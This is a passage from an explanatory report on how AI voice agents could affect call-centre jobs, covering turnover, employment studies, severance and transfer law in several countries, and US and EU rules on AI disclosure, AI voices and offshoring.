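| Also moves workers from those teams into vacancies elsewhere | 612 | 67% |
| Also dismisses 308 people | 920 | 100% |

Redeployment is harder than it sounds. A worker who knows a furniture shop's delivery rules would have to learn an insurer's claims rules, and might need another language or a licence. The insurer might also want to approve anyone who handled its calls.

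Total turnover, including new recruits, is higher. Estimates for American call centres commonly run from 30% to 45% a year, and at 40% the outsourcer could lose all 920 without dismissing anyone. Roger Entner of the research firm Recon Analytics explained the high turnover in Fierce Network's *FCC wants to crack down on offshore call centers*: "People can't stand being yelled at and it doesn't pay that well."

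But a high quit rate would probably not last. New recruits are the most likely to quit, and an outsourcer that stopped hiring would soon have none. People also resign less when other call centres aren't hiring. And the best workers might leave first because they can find other jobs most easily, though the outsourcer would need them for the calls the AI agents couldn't handle.

Reducing staff through resignations spares the current workers, but it takes an opportunity from people who would otherwise have been hired. Most of them would be young, since call centres often provide a first office job.

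### What has happened to employment so far?

The oldest good evidence concerns software that helps workers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found in data from 2020 and 2021 that such software made workers 15% faster, which would have let the company handle the same number of problems with about 13% fewer hours of work. The study measured what the workers achieved, not how many the company went on to employ. It also found that the most experienced workers gained little speed and that the quality of their work fell slightly, so the software reduced the advantage of experience.

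In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to track employment in occupations that AI could affect to different degrees. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen in the most exposed occupations, including customer service, while employment of older workers in those occupations had held steady. In August 2026, they put employment of young people in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. An equally important point is in that paper's title, which begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

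The gap could have causes besides AI. Customer service is easy to move abroad, and Concentrix reports that its clients are doing so. A job that moved from Ohio to Manila would appear in American payroll data as a job lost from an occupation exposed to AI.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no effect on pay or hours. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that included customer support, and linked the answers to official records. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time. But the data ended in 2024, when workers were mostly using chatbots to help with their own tasks. AI agents that answer the phone could have a much larger effect.

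The figures for the main call centre countries also point to slower hiring:

| Country | Employment | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | About 1.9 million in outsourcing of all kinds at the end of 2025, according to the industry association IBPAP | Up from 1.82 million a year earlier |
| India | About 1.65 million in call centres, payroll and similar work, Reuters reported in October 2025 | Growing by less than 17,000 a year, compared with 130,000 in the year to March 2023 |
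| United States | About 2.8 million customer service representatives in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics | Forecast to fall by 5% by 2034 |

India's figures are the most worrying for job seekers. Employment there was still growing, but by only about 1% a year. The American forecast looks milder, but it may be out of date because the Bureau made it before the voice models of 2026. The Bureau still expected about 340,000 openings a year, but almost all were to replace people who leave, and those would disappear first if employers stopped hiring replacements.

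Some companies have cut jobs outright. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said in September 2025 that AI agents had allowed the company to reduce its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of the affected workers into sales and other work. Other companies, including Commonwealth Bank, announced cuts but later reversed them.

Large outsourcers kept hiring in 2025. TaskUs grew from about 59,000 people to 65,500, and Concentrix from about 450,000 to 455,000. Charter, the cable company taking over Cox, has said it will bring Cox's call centre jobs back to the United States, Fierce Network reports. The industry's workforce hasn't collapsed so far, but large losses remain possible, because both outsourcers' sales growth slowed or reversed in 2026.

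### How the remaining work changes

The remaining workers would take fewer but harder calls. With the earlier mix of 70 simple calls to 30 difficult ones, a worker who spends 70% of an eight-hour shift talking would handle about 58 calls, 17 of them difficult. Once the AI agent resolved the simple ones, the same worker would handle about 34 calls, all of them difficult. The number of upset or confused customers per shift would roughly double.

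This could make turnover worse just when the outsourcer needs experienced people. To limit turnover, the outsourcer could expect fewer calls from each worker, give workers more authority to solve problems, or pay them more. Each of these would reduce the savings from automation.

Some workers would supervise the AI agents. They would read transcripts of failed calls, correct the written procedures and check that the agents had done what they had told customers they had done. These jobs suit experienced workers because they require knowledge of the client's business. Automation would save money only if there were far fewer of these jobs than the ones they replaced.

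Monitoring is also becoming more thorough. Supervisors used to listen to a small sample of each worker's calls, but software can now transcribe and score every one. That can be fairer to a worker whom a supervisor happened to hear on a bad day, but it also means that workers are always observed. Since February 2025, the EU has banned employers from using software to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Outsourcers there can still analyse whether a customer sounds angry.

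The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a large union, sees AI and offshoring as parts of the same problem. Its president, Claude Cummings Jr., wants customers to have a right to a human representative, Fierce Network reports. Such a right would protect jobs as well as customers. In the Philippines, the outsourcing industry association IBPAP argues that AI will change jobs more than it removes them and that workers need retraining. Both organisations have an interest in what they argue, because the union needs members and the association wants clients to keep sending work to the country.

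### Notice and severance

Dismissal rules depend on where the workers are, not where Yellow.ai is listed. The company has not said where it will buy call centres, but it wants to expand in North America and Europe, and many outsourcers that serve clients in those regions employ workers in the Philippines or India. All the rules in the table were in force in late 2026.

| Where the workers are | When the rules apply | Minimum notice or consultation | Severance for four years' service |
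|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal law) | Employers with at least 100 full-time workers, if they close a site or make a mass layoff | 60 days | None |
| United Kingdom | At least 20 redundancies at one site within 90 days | Consultation starts 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days for 100 or more | About four weeks' pay for most workers, up to a weekly cap |
| Philippines | Dismissal because of labour-saving technology or redundancy | One month, to the worker and the labour department | Four months' pay |
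| India | Retrenchment of workers with at least a year's service | One month, or pay instead | About two months' pay |

The earlier model of an outsourcer's profits included three months' severance for each dismissed worker. That would be generous in the United States but too little for long-serving workers in the Philippines. Dismissing people can therefore be expensive in the Philippines, where automation saves least because labour is cheap.

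US federal law counts a layoff as "mass" if it affects at least 50 people who make up a third of the workers at a site, or at least 500 people. Employers generally have to add up smaller cuts made within 90 days, but an outsourcer that dismissed 40 people every four months might never have to give notice. Resignations don't count. The law also counts jobs by site, so it is unclear how it applies to people who work from home.

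Some states require more. New York requires 90 days' notice from employers with 50 or more full-time workers, and since March 2025 it has asked them whether automation contributed to the cuts. New Jersey requires 90 days' notice and a week's severance for each year of service.

India's rules come from the Industrial Relations Code, which took effect in November 2025. The code doesn't cover managers or better-paid supervisors. Large factories, mines and plantations need government permission to dismiss workers, but call centres don't.

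### What happens to workers when someone buys their employer?

If Yellow.ai buys an outsourcer's shares, the workers keep the same employer and contracts. The new owner can dismiss them only in the ways the old owner could.

Workers are less secure if Yellow.ai buys the client contracts and equipment instead. In the United States, the buyer can usually choose whom to hire. If it hires most of a unionised workforce to do the same work, it normally has to bargain with the union. The buyer must also give notice of any mass layoff after the sale.

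In the EU and the UK, workers transfer automatically with the business and keep their terms. A buyer cannot lawfully dismiss them because of the transfer, but it can dismiss them for an economic, technical or organisational reason that involves changes to the workforce. Replacing workers with AI agents could qualify, but the buyer would still have to follow redundancy rules.

British law extends this protection to many changes of supplier. If a bank moves its call centre contract from one outsourcer to another, the team that mainly works for that bank usually moves to the new outsourcer as well. An outsourcer that wins a client by promising cheap AI agents could therefore end up employing the old supplier's workers.

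In India, a transferred worker is entitled to notice and compensation unless the new employer offers continuous service on terms at least as good. In the Philippines, a buyer of assets generally doesn't have to take on the workers, and the seller owes them severance if it lets them go.

### Telling customers that they are talking to AI

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply AI systems to make sure people know they are dealing with one, unless it is obvious. As the supplier, Yellow.ai would have this duty even if a client or an outsourcer ran the service, and even though its headquarters are outside the EU. Nexus Vox can copy a person's voice, so Yellow.ai could hardly argue that customers would find it obvious they were talking to an AI. A sentence at the start of the call would be enough to tell them.

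The United States has no general federal rule of this kind. Several states have narrower ones:

- California has banned bots since 2019 from posing as people online in order to sell something or influence a vote.
- Maine has required businesses since 2025 to disclose a chatbot that might mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it was human.
- Utah requires a business to admit that it is using AI if a customer clearly asks. In some regulated occupations, it must volunteer the information in high-risk conversations.

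An outsourcer with customers across the country would probably find it easiest to disclose AI on every call.

### The right to reach a person

Few laws go as far as the CWA would like. Spain's customer service law, passed in December 2025, comes closest. It covers large companies and providers of essential services such as energy, telecoms and banking, which have until late December 2026 to comply. Customers can insist on speaking to a person, and 95% of those who ask should wait less than three minutes. An outsourcer with Spanish clients would have to keep enough workers on duty to meet that standard, however good its AI agents were.

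A narrower EU rule has applied to financial services sold at a distance since 19 June 2026. A company that uses a chatbot to explain a loan or an insurance policy must let the customer ask for a person before signing and, in justified cases, afterwards.

American customers have no general right of this kind, although many seem to want one. Entner told Fierce Network that Recon Analytics had surveyed more than 75,000 people and found their satisfaction with AI chatbots "atrocious". In another survey, 71% of business decision makers said service providers' use of AI had led to better outcomes. Customers don't choose the outsourcer, so without a legal right, those who dislike AI agents depend on the outsourcer's client to take their preferences into account.

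### Artificial voices on outgoing calls

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use an artificial or recorded voice. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, ruled that the restriction covers AI-generated voices. A company generally needs the customer's consent before an AI agent calls a mobile phone, and written consent if the call is for marketing. The agent must also identify the business at the start of the call.

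The law doesn't apply in this way when the customer makes the call, so it doesn't affect most ordinary customer service. It matters for payment reminders, delivery updates and sales. Customers can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the company knowingly broke the law. Ten thousand reminders without consent could cost at least $5 million, as much as the model outsourcer earns in a year. Both the outsourcer and its client can be liable.

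The FCC's ruling was still in force in late 2026, but the Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that courts don't have to follow the agency's reading of the act. A company would be taking a large risk if it relied on a judge to decide that an AI voice isn't "artificial".

### The FCC's plan to limit offshore call centres

On 26 March 2026 the FCC voted unanimously to propose new rules on foreign call centres. The rules would apply to providers of phone, mobile, cable and satellite television services, and to their affiliates that sell internet access, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Limit Offshore Customer Service* (2026). The FCC has no direct authority over foreign outsourcers, but the rules would affect them through their contracts with these companies.

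The main proposal would cap the share of customer service calls that a provider may send abroad, possibly at 30%. Workers abroad would have to pass an English test and say at the start of each call that they are outside the United States. The customer could then ask for an American worker. Only American call centres could handle some requests, such as password changes.

A cap could give telecoms companies a stronger reason to automate, although the FCC presents its plan as good for American jobs. The table applies the cap to the earlier example of 100 calls, with workers costing $30 an hour in the United States and $12 abroad, and an AI agent costing 8 cents a minute.

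| Cost of 100 calls | No cap | 30% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Workers only | $166 | $340 |
| AI agent, then workers | $113 | $113 to $203 |
| Saved by using the AI agent | $53 | $137 to $227 |

Where the result falls in the range would depend on which calls the final rules count towards the total. If the 70 calls that the AI agent resolves count, the remaining 30 can all go abroad without exceeding the cap. If only calls to workers count, 21 of those 30 have to go to Americans. Either way, the cap would more than double the saving from AI.

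This supports the CWA's criticism of the plan. In a statement on the proposal, the CWA recognised parts of its own policy in it but called the FCC's approach "insufficient" because AI agents threaten the same jobs and the FCC can regulate only telecoms companies.

Businesses object for other reasons. In a July 2026 reply to the first round of comments, Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that the rules were bad policy and that no supportive comment had offered a meaningful defence of the FCC's legal authority to make them (Crenshaw, 2026). CTIA, the wireless industry's association, attacked the FCC's assumptions about the security of foreign call centres (National Law Review, *THESE CALL CENTERS ARE SECURE*, 2026). Both groups represent companies that would have to pay for the change, but Davis Wright Tremaine also expects legal challenges, partly because courts no longer have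 to defer to an agency's view of its own powers.

The FCC's plan was still a proposal in late 2026. The agency published it in April as *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026) and later extended the deadline for replies to 29 June. It does not appear to have adopted final rules since then.

### The Keep Call Centers in America bill

A bill in Congress would cover many more companies. Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* on 29 July 2025. A House version followed on 12 August, according to U.S. Congress records.

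The first part is about moving jobs abroad. PolicySoup's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* says an employer that relocated a call centre, or contracted at least 30% of its call volume overseas, would have to tell the Department of Labor 120 days in advance. The department would put the employer on a public list, and the employer couldn't receive new federal grants or guaranteed loans for five years. Senator Gallego's office's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025) adds that a listed employer that already had a grant would pay a monthly penalty of 8.3% of the money received, which would come to almost the whole amount over a year. Employers could get off the list by bringing the jobs back. Call centre work on federal contracts would have to stay in the United States.

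An outsourcer that replaced its American workers with AI agents would not be moving work overseas, so this part of the bill apparently wouldn't apply to it. The bill would only require the Department of Labor to report on jobs lost to AI in call centre work for the federal government.

The second part would affect Yellow.ai much more. Businesses would have to tell customers at the start of a conversation that they were dealing with AI and, if asked, transfer them immediately to a person in the United States. Businesses would also have to certify each year that they had complied, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the rules.

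In the example of 100 calls, suppose that 20 of the 70 customers with simple requests asked for a person after half a minute. If each then spent four minutes with an American worker, costs would rise by about $52, after subtracting the AI agent's unused time. That would cancel nearly all of the $53 that an outsourcer with workers abroad saved by using the agent. Customers who reached a foreign worker could demand the same transfer, so the bill would also raise the cost of answering calls from abroad without an AI agent. The outsourcer could best protect its savings by using an AI agent good enough that few customers asked for a person.

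None of this is law. PolicySoup listed the Senate bill as still in committee in mid-2026. If neither chamber's version becomes law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce the bill again.
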